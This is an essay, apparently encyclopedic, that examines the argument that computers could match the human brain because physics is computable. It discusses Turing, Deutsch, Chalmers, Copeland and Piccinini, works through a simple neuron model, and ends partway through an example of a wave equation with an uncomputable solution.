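# Can machines match the human brain? The argument from the computability of nature

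## The argument and the terms it uses

The computability argument holds that a computer could in principle do whatever a human brain does, because brains are part of nature and nature follows mathematical laws. The British mathematician Alan Turing presented an early version on the radio in 1951. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have debated it since, mostly when discussing whether something about the mind prevents artificial intelligence (AI) from ever equalling human intelligence.

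Written out, the argument has five steps, and people who use it often add a sixth:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. Physical processes follow laws that mathematics can express.
3. A computer can work out, to any accuracy needed, whatever follows such laws.
4. So a computer with enough time and memory could reproduce what a brain does.
5. So a machine could match human capability.
6. So people can build human-level AI.

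Steps 1 to 3 are premises, and if they are true of brains, step 4 follows. Step 5 also requires the assumption that human capability consists in what the brain does, given suitable connections to the rest of the world. Step 6 requires much more, although it is easy to think that defending step 4 is enough. The first five steps don't address what resources the program would need or whether anyone knows how to write it.

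### Turing machines and computability

"Computer" in step 3 has an exact meaning, based on the idealised machine that Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. For each symbol the head reads, the rules specify what the machine writes, which way it moves, and whether it stops. For example, a machine needs only two rules to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. If it reads a stroke, it moves one square to the right, and if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. If this machine starts at the left end of a row of three strokes, it leaves four.

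Something is computable if some Turing machine can obtain it. For a whole number, the machine must give the exact answer. A real number may have endless decimals, so the machine must print its digits one after another, to as many places as requested. Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), gives one-third, π and e as examples. He also explains that some real numbers must be uncomputable, because the possible programs can be numbered with whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers. There are therefore too few programs to compute every real number.

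The halting function is the standard example of a function that is exactly defined but not computable. Its value is 1 if a given Turing machine eventually stops on a given input, and 0 if it runs for ever. If some Turing machine H could compute this function, a programmer could use H to build a second machine, D. D would take the description of a machine and use H to find out whether that machine stops when given its own description as input. D would then run for ever if H outputs 1, and stop if H outputs 0. Given its own description, D would stop if and only if it runs for ever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

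The halting function is precisely defined but not computable, so something can follow a mathematical rule without being computable. Accepting step 2 therefore doesn't commit someone to step 3.

Turing also showed that a single machine, the universal machine, can simulate any other Turing machine. When the rules of another machine are written on its tape, it follows them and prints whatever that machine would have printed. Ordinary computers also have this property, called universality, up to the limits of their memory, which is why the same laptop can play chess and do the payroll with no change to its hardware.

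### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical version

The Church-Turing thesis and the physical Church-Turing thesis are different claims with similar names. The American logician Alonzo Church reached the first in 1936, independently of Turing. The second came about half a century later.

- The Church-Turing thesis: whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules, a Turing machine can calculate.
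- The physical Church-Turing thesis: a universal machine can compute the behaviour of every physical system, to any accuracy asked for.

The first thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following rules, with paper and pencil, a finite list of exact instructions, and no insight or ingenuity. In the 1930s, people called "computers" did such work for a living. Turing argued for the thesis from the limits of such a clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance, changes one symbol at a time, and has a finite number of relevant states of mind. A Turing machine can copy every move of anyone who works like that. Logicians have another reason to trust the thesis: several very different definitions of "calculable by rule" turned out to cover exactly the same functions.

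None of this is evidence about storms or neurons. A neuron does not follow written instructions as a clerk does, and the arguments of 1936 do not rule out that it could do something no clerk could. In an earlier edition of the same encyclopedia entry, Copeland left open whether a complete neuroscience will need functions that no rule-following person can calculate. Inferring from the first thesis that a computer can simulate a brain is a common mistake, which critics have named the Church-Turing fallacy.

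The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram proposed separate versions of the physical thesis in 1985. It is a claim about nature, so its truth depends on the laws of physics. It includes the words "to any accuracy" because a quantity that varies smoothly can take values whose digits no Turing machine can print. In an article also called *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) wrote that they knew of "not a shred of evidence" that even the strongest form of the physical thesis is false in the actual universe, but they thought it "most premature" to assert that it is true.

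That verdict may damage the computability argument less than it seems to, because step 3 requires only that a computer can follow a brain, for a human lifetime at most. The strongest form of the physical thesis covers every question one could ask about a physical system, including what it will do over unlimited time. Step 3 could therefore be true of brains even if the physical thesis failed for some exotic physical systems. But a defender has to argue for step 3 from what brains are like, and can't claim the certainty of the 1936 result for it.

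### Simulation, emulation and functional match

"Reproduce what a brain does", in step 4, can mean more than one thing.

A simulation is a computation that reproduces how a system changes over time, to a stated accuracy. For example, a program that gives the angle of a pendulum every hundredth of a second, correct to a tenth of a degree, is a simulation of the pendulum. A simulation need not use the same process as the system it simulates. Copeland and Shagrir mention the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that all update at the same instant, each switching on or off depending on its neighbours. A Turing machine changes only one square at a time, so it cannot update all the cells at once, but it can work through them in turn and produce the same next grid. In Copeland and Shagrir's terms, it then simulates the game without duplicating it.

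An emulation is a simulation that copies a system's inner workings closely enough to behave as the original does. For example, some programs emulate old games consoles by imitating them part by part. A good one will run any cartridge made for the console, including those its programmer never tried, and will reproduce the original glitches. Emulating a brain would similarly mean imitating its parts and their connections.

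A functional match is looser, requiring only that a machine do the same range of tasks as well as a human, by whatever internal means. A pocket calculator matches an accountant at multiplication, though nothing inside it resembles the accountant's brain. A machine that matched humans at everything they do with their minds would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Authors differ on details such as which tasks count and how good the human in the comparison has to be. A calculator is plainly not an AGI, nor is a program that only plays chess. A single system that could do the work of both a lawyer and a physicist, as well as they do it, would at least be a candidate.

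A faithful emulation of a human brain, running at a useful speed, would be a functional match for that brain. But a machine might match human ability even if nobody could ever copy a brain, so step 5 could be true and step 4 false.

### Turing's talk of May 1951

Turing gave his talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) on BBC radio's Third Programme on 15 May, as the third of five talks by British computing pioneers. No recording survives, but Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, reconstructed the occasion from the BBC's transcripts. Newspapers had taken to calling the new machines "electronic brains". The first speaker, Douglas Hartree, had warned listeners against the phrase because the machine only carries out "literally and blindly" what a programmer has thought out for it. Turing told them that the phrase was not altogether unreasonable.

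He started from universality, the idea that a digital computer will replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results, because one can program it to calculate what the other machine would have printed. It will not, he said, replace a bulldozer or a telescope. He concluded that if real brains "are a sort of machine", then a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain. He gave no argument for the premise that brains are machines. Jones remarks that this view of the brain has a long history in materialist philosophy and remains controversial.

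Turing then listed assumptions that he said people could reasonably challenge. One was that the thing to be imitated is more like a calculator than a bulldozer, which he thought harmless because the subject was brains, not feet or jaws. Another was that its behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation, which is close to step 3. Turing knew that the astronomer Sir Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such prediction impossible even in theory, and he reported this serious doubt without answering it. He had drawn on Eddington's work as a young man, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. His listing of predictability as an assumption indicates that he did not think his 1936 work had settled it, and Copeland finds no textual evidence that he ever held the physical thesis.

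Part of an answer to Eddington appears later in the talk, where Turing discussed free will. He suggested that a machine could let its behaviour depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. If brains are partly random, a computer with a source of randomness need not predict which of several things a particular brain will do next. It only needs to do each of them with the right frequency. Such a computer would not forecast one individual's next move, but step 5 requires only human capability. Step 5 still requires that a computer can work out the right frequencies.

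Turing's last two assumptions concerned the "enough time and memory" of step 4. He thought that the computers of 1951 might well be fast enough but lacked the storage, and he guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. Freddie Williams, who had helped devise that machine's electronic memory, spoke later in the same series of finding room for about half a million binary digits. If that was the size of the Manchester store, Turing's minimum comes to about 50 million digits, or six megabytes, a small fraction of what any phone now holds. He said "at least", so later hardware does not refute him, but the figure shows how uncertain such estimates are.

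Turing was more worried about the program. He explained that imitating a more complicated brain requires a bigger computer, not a more complicated one, because the complication goes into the program. He compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, where the writer cannot get enough paper and would not know what to put on it anyway. He concluded that the wisest criticism of talk about electronic brains is that "we do not at present know how this should be done", and he fully agreed with it. He still expected someone to find the program, and he thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's.

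He also suggested that programmers need not understand how their orders lead to the machine's later behaviour, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. He believed that programming the machine would be closely related to teaching. If he was right, not knowing how a brain works is a weaker obstacle to step 6 than it looks, because people might get a working program without being able to write down how thinking is done.

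### Four senses of "possible"

Arguments about whether human-level AI is "possible" go wrong when they confuse different kinds of obstacle. Turing distinguished two kinds in his island example, a shortage of paper and a shortage of things to write. Four senses of "possible" need to be distinguished here.

In the weakest sense, a thing is possible if it involves no contradiction. Logicians have described a Turing machine that does each operation in half the time of the one before. If the first operation takes one minute, the machine completes infinitely many operations within two minutes and can then give any value of the halting function. This description is consistent, so the machine is possible in the weakest sense, but nobody has shown that anything could work that way.

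The next sense is that the laws of physics allow it. Brains exist, so physics allows human capability in some material, and the dispute is over whether it allows the same in a digital computer. A Turing machine never runs out of tape, so a process can be computable even if the universe doesn't contain enough matter to store the working. Step 4 addresses this with the condition "enough time and memory".

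A computation can be physically possible but require too much time or other resources to be practical. For example, one sure way to test whether a formula of elementary logic is true in all cases is to try every combination of true and false for its variables. A hundred variables have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when the resources needed to solve it grow only moderately with its size, usually as a polynomial. This method does not meet that standard because every added variable doubles the work.

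Last, people may have the resources to do something but not yet know how. This was Turing's complaint about the missing program. Unlike the other three senses, this one depends on the date, because someone may later learn how to do what nobody knew how to do in 1951. The computability argument, if it succeeds, establishes possibility in the second sense. Step 6 is about what people can build, which also requires possibility in the third and fourth senses.

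### Which steps the objections deny

Anyone who thinks the mind is something beyond the physical brain either rejects step 1 or accepts it but denies that capability comes from the brain alone. The rest of the argument will not persuade them, as Turing acknowledged with his "if".

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject step 2 of the argument because they hold that living brains are complex systems for which nobody can write an adequate mathematical model. Their objection would stand even if brains obeyed every law of physics, because they dispute the inference from laws for the parts to a usable description of the whole.

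Others accept the mathematics but deny step 3, arguing that some laws can be written down even though no Turing machine can compute their consequences. The halting function shows that this idea is coherent. Whether anything in nature, particularly the brain, follows such laws is a question for physics.

Other critics argue against step 5 directly. They use Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems of arithmetic cannot prove, to argue that human mathematicians can do something no algorithm can. If they are right, step 5 is false, and one of the earlier steps must be false too, because together those steps imply step 5. These critics then need to explain which earlier step is false.

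The claim that a simulated brain would not think is compatible with steps 1 to 4. John Searle, the philosopher best known for this claim, thought the answer to whether a computer could simulate the brain's operations was "demonstrably 'Yes'" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He disputes what can be concluded from this. He can accept step 5 if "capability" means performance, but he denies it if the term includes understanding or experience.

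Doubts about how much of a brain a copy would have to include, and what resources it would take to run, count against reaching step 6 through step 4. They don't apply to a machine that gets its abilities some other way.

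## The case that a brain can be computed because physics can

Step 3 of the argument, that a computer can work out whatever follows from the laws brains obey, needs support from physics. David Deutsch offered the most ambitious support by proposing that one type of machine can simulate every physical object. If he is right, we can know that a computer could simulate a brain without studying brains in particular.

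### Deutsch's principle

Every computation is a physical process. A person multiplying on an abacus and a silicon chip running a flight simulator have little in common except that both obey the same laws of physics (Quanta Magazine, 2015). Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, concluded that the laws of physics determine what any object can compute. He wrote that calculators can multiply because those laws "happen to" permit objects that behave in the right way. Under different laws, mathematicians might know about multiplication and use it in proofs, but nobody could carry it out.

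His principle is that a universal machine working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". These systems include any object that someone could experiment on, including a brain. A machine works by finite means if each step takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite part of the machine moves during each step, and the rule for that movement can be written down in full. The minimum time excludes an imaginary machine that does each operation in half the time of the one before.

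Deutsch calls a simulation perfect if no experiment could distinguish it from the original. If experimenters prepare the machine and the original system in matching ways and make matching measurements, each result must have the same probability in both cases. The machine does not have to predict which result will occur on a given occasion, so Eddington's point about quantum indeterminacy is no objection to this principle.

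### Why Deutsch needed a quantum computer

The principle is so strict that a Turing machine does not satisfy it in classical (pre-quantum) physics. A classical pendulum can start from any angle in a continuous range, so it has as many possible starting states as there are real numbers. A Turing machine has only as many finite inputs as there are whole numbers, so most starting angles have no exact counterpart on its tape. A program can simulate the pendulum to within a billionth of a degree, but Deutsch did not count approximations as perfect.

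He therefore designed a universal quantum computer. Its memory consists of two-state quantum systems, now called qubits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, and measuring it gives 0 with probability cos²θ and 1 with probability sin²θ. The angle θ depends on how the qubit was prepared and can take any value, so the machine can reproduce any probability exactly, including one whose digits no Turing machine can print. A Turing machine with a supply of random digits can only approximate such a probability, though to any desired accuracy. When someone measures two qubits in turn, the results can also show correlations that no classical system can reproduce, according to a theorem of the physicist John Bell.

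Deutsch's proof that this is enough relies on the third law of thermodynamics, by which no finite process can cool an object to absolute zero. Every real object therefore keeps interacting with its surroundings, which slightly blurs its behaviour. If each possible behaviour is pictured as a point in a space, the blurring guarantees that a physically realizable point has some room around it in every direction. The quantum computer can produce points scattered densely through this space, so some of them always surround the point for the behaviour being simulated. By choosing among those at random with the right probabilities, the computer reproduces that behaviour exactly. The proof covers any system with a finite number of perfectly distinguishable states. For an idealised object at absolute zero, the computer can only approximate the behaviour, though to any desired accuracy.

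The quantum computer still cannot compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot. A Turing machine can list the weight of every combination of 0s and 1s in the quantum memory and update the list at each step, to any accuracy. If the quantum computer gives some answer with high probability, the Turing machine will find that answer too. It may take far longer, because 300 qubits have about 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Neither machine can compute the halting function. This result applies to machines of Deutsch's design. The general rules of quantum theory also allow processes that would produce the values of an uncomputable function, though nobody has found one in nature.

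The computability argument does not depend on quantum computers, because step 3 requires only an accurate simulation, not a perfect one. If Deutsch's principle holds, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could also simulate a brain to any desired accuracy.

Deutsch did not claim to have proved that the principle holds in nature. No experiment could refute it directly, because there are infinitely many programs and nobody could check that all of them fail to simulate a suspected exception. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which physicists would give up only if a theory that contradicts it passed its tests. A theory that contradicts Deutsch's principle might predict, for example, that a certain device can determine in a fixed time whether any given program will stop. Experimenters could run the programs on an ordinary computer, and if one of them stopped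 after the device had indicated it would run for ever, the theory would be false. Deutsch saw nothing illogical in such a theory. He thought that physicists' limited knowledge favoured his principle, but that the question "must remain open" until they understood the universe better.

### Deutsch's essay of 2012

Deutsch later applied the principle to AI in a magazine essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished in abridged form. He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal, meaning that some program can emulate whatever the laws of physics require objects to do, in arbitrarily fine detail, given enough time and memory. John Searle had compared the idea of the mind as a program to older metaphors based on steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch answered that universality follows from the known laws of physics, so it is not a metaphor. He also rejected the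 suggestion that brains owe their special abilities to quantum computation, and reported that most researchers in the field agree with him.

He was just as firm that nobody knew how to write the program. In his view, the field had made no progress in six decades, and nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought it lacked a theory of how people create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that until someone makes this account precise, programmers cannot say what an AGI has to do. He considered this a problem for philosophy, not for computer science or brain research.

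These two claims are compatible because universality concerns what physics allows, while the missing program concerns what people know how to do. Landgrebe and Smith attack the first claim by arguing that nobody can write an adequate model of a brain for the computer to run. The second claim has dated more. Deutsch made it before the large language models of the 2020s, and few people would now describe the field as he did. Better chatbots would not have satisfied him, though, since he classed chatbots among the programs that have nothing to do with AGI.

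He even suggested that the answer "cannot be all that difficult". He argued that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information needed must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But those differences act on a brain built mostly by the DNA we share. Similarly, a short change to a long program can add a new ability, but knowing that change isn't enough to write the whole program.

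The "must" in the essay is also stronger than anything in the 1985 paper. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012), from the same year as the essay, describes the computability of nature as a principle currently regarded as metaphysical and proposes making it a law of physics. It introduces the theory's principles as guesses. If the computability of nature is a conjecture that physicists have yet to adopt as a law, the conclusion that AGI must be possible depends on that conjecture being true, at least of brains.

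### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers put forward an argument in *The Singularity* (2010) that goes through brains specifically and aims at a stronger conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

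He used "AI" to mean AI at least as intelligent as a human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. The qualification in the conclusion covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

Chalmers's first premise is that the brain is a machine, by which he means a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. A machine in this sense need not be a computer. Hearts and kidneys are machines too, and he saw no reason to make an exception for the brain.

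The third premise also requires little. He used "emulation" to mean simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A machine that behaved like a person in this way would match human performance, which is enough for the argument whether or not the machine would have experiences.

Most of the difficulty is in the second premise. Chalmers supported it partly from physics: if a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, it can emulate any machine by simulating the processes in it. He also noted that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. The physical argument, if correct, shows that an emulation is possible in principle, but not that people will have the resources or data to build one, within centuries or ever. Past progress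 is evidence that they will, but extrapolating from simpler organs to the brain is much less secure than deriving a conclusion from a law of physics. Chalmers's conclusion about the future therefore depends on a forecast as well as on the kind of claim Deutsch made.

### One neuron, step by step

Both arguments assume that a computer can turn a law of nature into a calculation, and a simple model of a nerve cell shows how. A neuron's membrane keeps a voltage between the inside and outside of the cell. Incoming signals push the voltage up, charge leaks away through the membrane, and if the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse to other cells. The leaky integrate-and-fire model reduces this to one equation and one rule:

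τ dV/dt = −(V − V<sub>rest</sub>) + D

Here V is the voltage, V<sub>rest</sub> is the level it returns to without input, D is the drive from incoming signals (in millivolts), and the time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage responds. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to V<sub>rest</sub>.

Suppose that τ is 20 ms, the resting voltage is −65 mV, the threshold is −50 mV, and a steady drive of 20 mV begins when the neuron is at rest. For a steady drive, mathematicians can solve the equation exactly:

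V(t) = −65 + 20(1 − e<sup>−t/20</sup>)

The neuron fires when V has risen by 15 mV. At that point e<sup>−t/20</sup> = 1/4, so t = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 ms.

A computer can get the same result without this formula. It only has to work out how fast the voltage is changing now, assume that the rate stays the same for a short time, and repeat. At the start the voltage is rising at 20/20 = 1 mV per millisecond, so after a step of 1 ms it is −64 mV. The rate is now (20 − 1)/20 = 0.95, and the next step brings it to −63.05 mV. After 27 steps the voltage is still just below −50 mV, and at the 28th it passes the threshold. Shorter steps give a better answer:

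| Length of step | Steps until firing | Firing time | Error in voltage after 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 28 | 28 ms | 0.19 mV |
| 0.1 ms | 277 | 27.7 ms | 0.018 mV |
| 0.01 ms | 2,772 | 27.72 ms | 0.0018 mV |

Taking ten times as many steps reduces the error to about a tenth, so any chosen accuracy can be reached by making the steps short enough. This is what "to any accuracy" means in step 3. The computer uses only arithmetic on numbers with finitely many digits, even though the equation describes a smooth change.

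The stepping method also works when no formula exists. If the drive D rises and falls irregularly, as it does in a living brain, the exact solution above no longer applies, but the program can still run by using a new value of D at each step. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, points out that most systems of equations cannot be solved with a formula, and that scientists study them by this kind of approximation. The lack of a formula therefore does not show that a process is uncomputable.

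The example leaves out almost everything that makes brains hard to model. A real neuron has branches that process signals before they reach the cell body, many types of channel that let charged atoms through the membrane, and connections that strengthen or weaken with use. The model does not explain firing, which the modeller adds as a rule. The modeller also chose the four numbers, whereas someone copying a particular brain would have to measure them. The equation is easy to solve, but mathematicians have found others that are exactly defined and have uncomputable solutions, so a computable model of one neuron cannot prove that every natural process is computable. The example only illustrates what it would mean for step 3 to be true of a brain.

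### Brains vary smoothly

In the neuron model, a tiny difference in drive can sometimes decide whether the neuron fires. With a drive of exactly 15 mV, the voltage approaches the threshold but never reaches it, while a drive of 15.01 mV makes the neuron fire after about 146 ms. If a brain's behaviour depends on differences like this, a computer that rounds its numbers may seem bound to get that behaviour wrong.

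In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing agreed that the nervous system is continuous and that a small error in the size of an incoming impulse could make a large difference to the outgoing one. He replied with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with smoothly varying quantities. If someone asks it for π, its answer will be slightly off, and a digital computer can't predict exactly how. But the digital computer can choose at random between values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable probabilities. Turing claimed only that a questioner who sees just the typed answers would then find it very hard to tell which machine is which. This supports the case for matching a brain's function better than the case for copying a particular brain.

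Defenders also argue that noise in the brain limits how precise a simulation needs to be. Channels in the membrane open and close at random, and heat keeps molecules moving, so the voltage of a real neuron fluctuates by much more than a hundredth of a millivolt. If two voltages differ by less than the noise, the rest of the brain cannot reliably respond to the difference. A standard computer number has 53 binary digits, enough to divide a range of 100 mV into steps of about 10<sup>−14</sup> mV. Rounding errors of that size are negligible compared with the random fluctuations that a good simulation would have to include.

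Piccinini raises the difficulty that some systems are chaotic, meaning that they magnify small differences exponentially. A simulation of a chaotic system stays close to the original for only a relatively short time. If brains are chaotic, a simulated brain would soon diverge from the brain it was copied from, even with errors of 10<sup>−14</sup> mV. But the original brain would also have behaved differently if its noise had been slightly different, and it would have been no less capable. Deutsch's standard requires the simulation to get the probabilities right, and chaos alone does not prevent that.

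The noise argument answers the worry that brains contain too much fine detail for a digital machine, but it assumes that the modeller has the laws right, including the laws for the noise. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a mistake in the model, such as a wrong rule for how connections strengthen, would push every affected cell in the same direction.

A different reply to the worry about continuity uses a limit on information. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of space with a given size and energy can contain only so much of it:

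I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

In this formula, I is the information in bits, R is the radius of a sphere around the object, E is the object's total energy, including the energy of its mass, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a 1.5 kg brain inside a sphere of radius 6.7 cm, the limit is about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Deutsch cited a related limit that depends only on the surface area of the region. For the same sphere, it is about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> bits, much looser but still finite.

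If the limit is correct, a brain has finitely many distinguishable states and cannot store the endless digits of an uncomputable number. During a human lifetime, a brain can receive only finitely many distinguishable sequences of input, so a finite table can list the probability of each response to each sequence, to any stated accuracy. Any finite table is computable because a program can contain it, and a program containing this table would reproduce what the brain does.

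This proves that a program exists but gives no way to find it. Similarly, some program contains the halting function's values for the first million Turing machines, but nobody knows a general method for working them out. The table for a brain would also be far too large for any physical computer to hold. The figure of 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits is an upper limit that would be the same for 1.5 kg of any other matter in the same space, so it doesn't estimate what a brain uses. The limit comes from theoretical work on black holes that nobody has tested directly, and Deutsch relied on it only on the condition that this theory is trustworthy. The finite bound therefore removes infinite precision as a possible source of uncomputability but leaves open whether brains follow laws that people could write down and use.

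### The Church-Turing fallacy

The main logical criticism is of arguments that skip the physics and treat the results of the 1930s as proof that a computer can simulate a brain. Copeland named this the Church-Turing fallacy, and Piccinini agrees with him.

The Church-Turing thesis would apply to a brain only if a person following rules could calculate what the brain does, which is the point in dispute.

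Piccinini finds perhaps the earliest example of this mistake in a 1951 remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that a suitable network of idealised neurons can realise anything one can describe completely and unambiguously. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that, by Turing's results, a standard computer with the right program and enough time and memory can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". Copeland shows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Searle relied on a similar misreading when he answered a confident "Yes" to the question whether a computer could simulate the brain. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a post on The Brains Blog, describes a contributor's astonishment at finding the mistake printed, against his wishes, in his encyclopedia entry on AI.

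A subtler version of the argument starts from the equivalence of several definitions of "calculable by rule". The computer scientist Allen Newell took this equivalence as a sign that the definitions capture everything any mechanism could do. Copeland replies that they were all attempts to describe the work of a human clerk, so their agreement is not evidence about what other mechanisms can do.

Copeland also objects to Deutsch's description of his principle as a more physical and "better defined" version of Turing's thesis. Copeland considers it a completely different claim. His complaint about the name is fair, but Deutsch did not commit the fallacy. Deutsch wrote in the same paper that nothing guarantees in advance that physical laws stay within the limits of algorithms, and he looked to physics for his evidence.

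### Bold and modest versions

To derive the computability of the brain, then, one needs a thesis about physical systems. Piccinini distinguishes two.

- The modest version: whatever function a computing mechanism computes, a Turing machine can compute it.
- The bold version: whatever function any physical system generates, by computing or in some other way, a Turing machine can compute it.

Piccinini finds the modest version quite plausible. Designs for machines that would violate it rely on things like exotic regions of spacetime, and there is little reason to think neurons have access to them. But the modest version applies to brains only if they are computing mechanisms, which is a question for neuroscience.

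The bold version applies to brains whether or not they compute, but Piccinini argues that it is false as it stands. A lump of radium could produce a 1 for every second in which an atom decays and a 0 for every other second. Over unlimited time, it would almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine can print, because there are far more infinite sequences than programs. The bold version also faces the continuity problem that Deutsch had with the pendulum.

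A defender can repair the thesis by requiring a computer to give only probabilities, to a stated accuracy. Piccinini doubts that even this version holds for every physical system, unless the standard of accuracy is so low that the claim becomes trivial. Two of his reasons, chaos and randomness, count against the repaired thesis only if a good simulation has to predict one particular system's path. His remaining reason is that some physical process might not be computable even approximately, and such a process, if found, would be a real counterexample.

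Piccinini also objects that the bold version trivializes computationalism, the theory that computations in the brain explain our mental capacities. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), separates two meanings of "simulate" that people confuse here. One digital computer simulates another by computing the same function. A weather program simulates a storm by producing an approximate description of how the storm develops, which does not imply that the storm computes. A computer can model rivers and rocks in this second sense too, so its ability to model a brain does not show that the brain computes.

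All of this is compatible with the computability argument. Step 3 requires only that a computer can simulate what the brain does, as it can simulate the storm. If neuroscientists discovered that brains do not compute in any interesting sense, computationalism would be false, but step 3 could still be true. The distinction between computing and being simulated by a computer matters more to the claim that a simulated brain would think, because a simulation may lack properties of the thing it simulates, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet.

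### The defence from known physics

In reply to the charge of fallacy, defenders agree that the physical thesis is an empirical conjecture but argue that the evidence favours it. Michael Nielsen's essay *Interesting problems*, written nearly twenty years after Deutsch's paper, explains why physicists expect the thesis to be true. They have simulated aircraft, explosions and the early universe, and Nielsen knew of no seriously proposed physical theory that violates it. He also admitted that they expect it partly out of prejudice, because they would like the world to be comprehensible. He thought the thesis held for Newtonian physics, with some caveats. As far as he knew, nobody had settled whether it held for general relativity or for the standard model, the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity.

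These gaps matter less for step 3, which requires only that the physics of warm, wet tissue in weak gravity be computable. So far, neuroscientists have described such tissue with the same kinds of equations that describe other electrical and chemical systems.

Defenders can also argue that a critic who denies step 3 on physical grounds needs a candidate for an uncomputable brain process, one that affects what people do, survives the noise in living tissue, and resists approximation by any program. The obvious candidate is a physical quantity whose endless digits encode an uncomputable function. But to use it, a brain would have to measure it with unlimited precision, and Piccinini notes that there is no evidence anyone can measure or prepare a quantity so exactly.

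The record of successful simulations is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it includes only systems for which scientists found good equations. Nobody has yet done that for a whole human brain. It seems more likely that this is because we don't know enough than because the brain is uncomputable, since nothing in the known physics of its parts suggests an uncomputable process. But this is an inference from the parts to the whole, and no one has confirmed it by simulating a whole brain.

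## Laws that can be written down but not computed

Mathematicians have found equations from physics with consequences that no Turing machine can compute. These results show that the gap between steps 2 and 3 of the argument appears in models of physical systems as well as in pure mathematics. Nearly all the proofs build the halting problem into a physical model.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of computing the halting function, which means determining which programs eventually stop. No program can do this in general, although anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop. For example, a program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If it is still running after a billion years, it may yet stop the next day. If a computable formula gave, for programs of each length, a number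 of steps after which any program still running will never stop, one could solve the halting problem by running each program for that many steps. So no such formula exists. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) explains that a true limit exists for each length but eventually outgrows every computable function.

Computer scientists call a family of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. Only infinite families can be undecidable. The single question of whether the program above ever stops is decidable, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

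Calude and colleagues also give an example from ordinary algebra. It uses functions built from the rational numbers, π and a variable x by adding, multiplying, and applying the sine and exponential functions. A computer can find the value of any such function at x = 2, to any accuracy. But no program can decide, for every such function, whether it equals zero for some real value of x.

AI theory has an example too. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an ideal learning agent in exact mathematical terms. The agent is uncomputable, but the paper also describes a computable version with limits on time and program length.

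### A wave with an uncomputable height

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a physical example in 1981. They proved that under the wave equation, which describes sound and light, a wave can start with a computable shape and later have an uncomputable one.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a wave is the same in every direction, starts at rest, and travels one metre per unit of time. Its starting displacement at distance r from the centre is f(r). The displacement at the centre at time t is then

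u(t) = f(t) + t f′(t)

where f′ is the slope of the starting shape. As the wave converges on the centre, slope turns into height. To get an uncomputable height, one therefore needs a starting shape with computable heights but an uncomputable slope at some point.

To construct one, number all the programs, run them all in parallel, and let a(n) be the number of the nth program to stop. Near r = 1, make the starting shape a sum of ripples, one for each n:

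f(r) = Σ 2<sup>−a(n)</sup> 2<sup>−n</sup> sin(2<sup>n</sup>(r − 1))

The ripples after the nth add less than 2<sup>−n</sup> to the height, so a computer can find the height at any point to any accuracy. But the nth ripple is so fine that its slope at r = 1 is 2<sup>−a(n)</sup>, even though its height is reduced by an extra factor. These slopes add up to a number whose kth binary digit is 1 if program k stops and 0 if it doesn't, so computing the number would solve the halting problem. Since f(1) = 0, this number is also the height of the wave at the centre at time 1.

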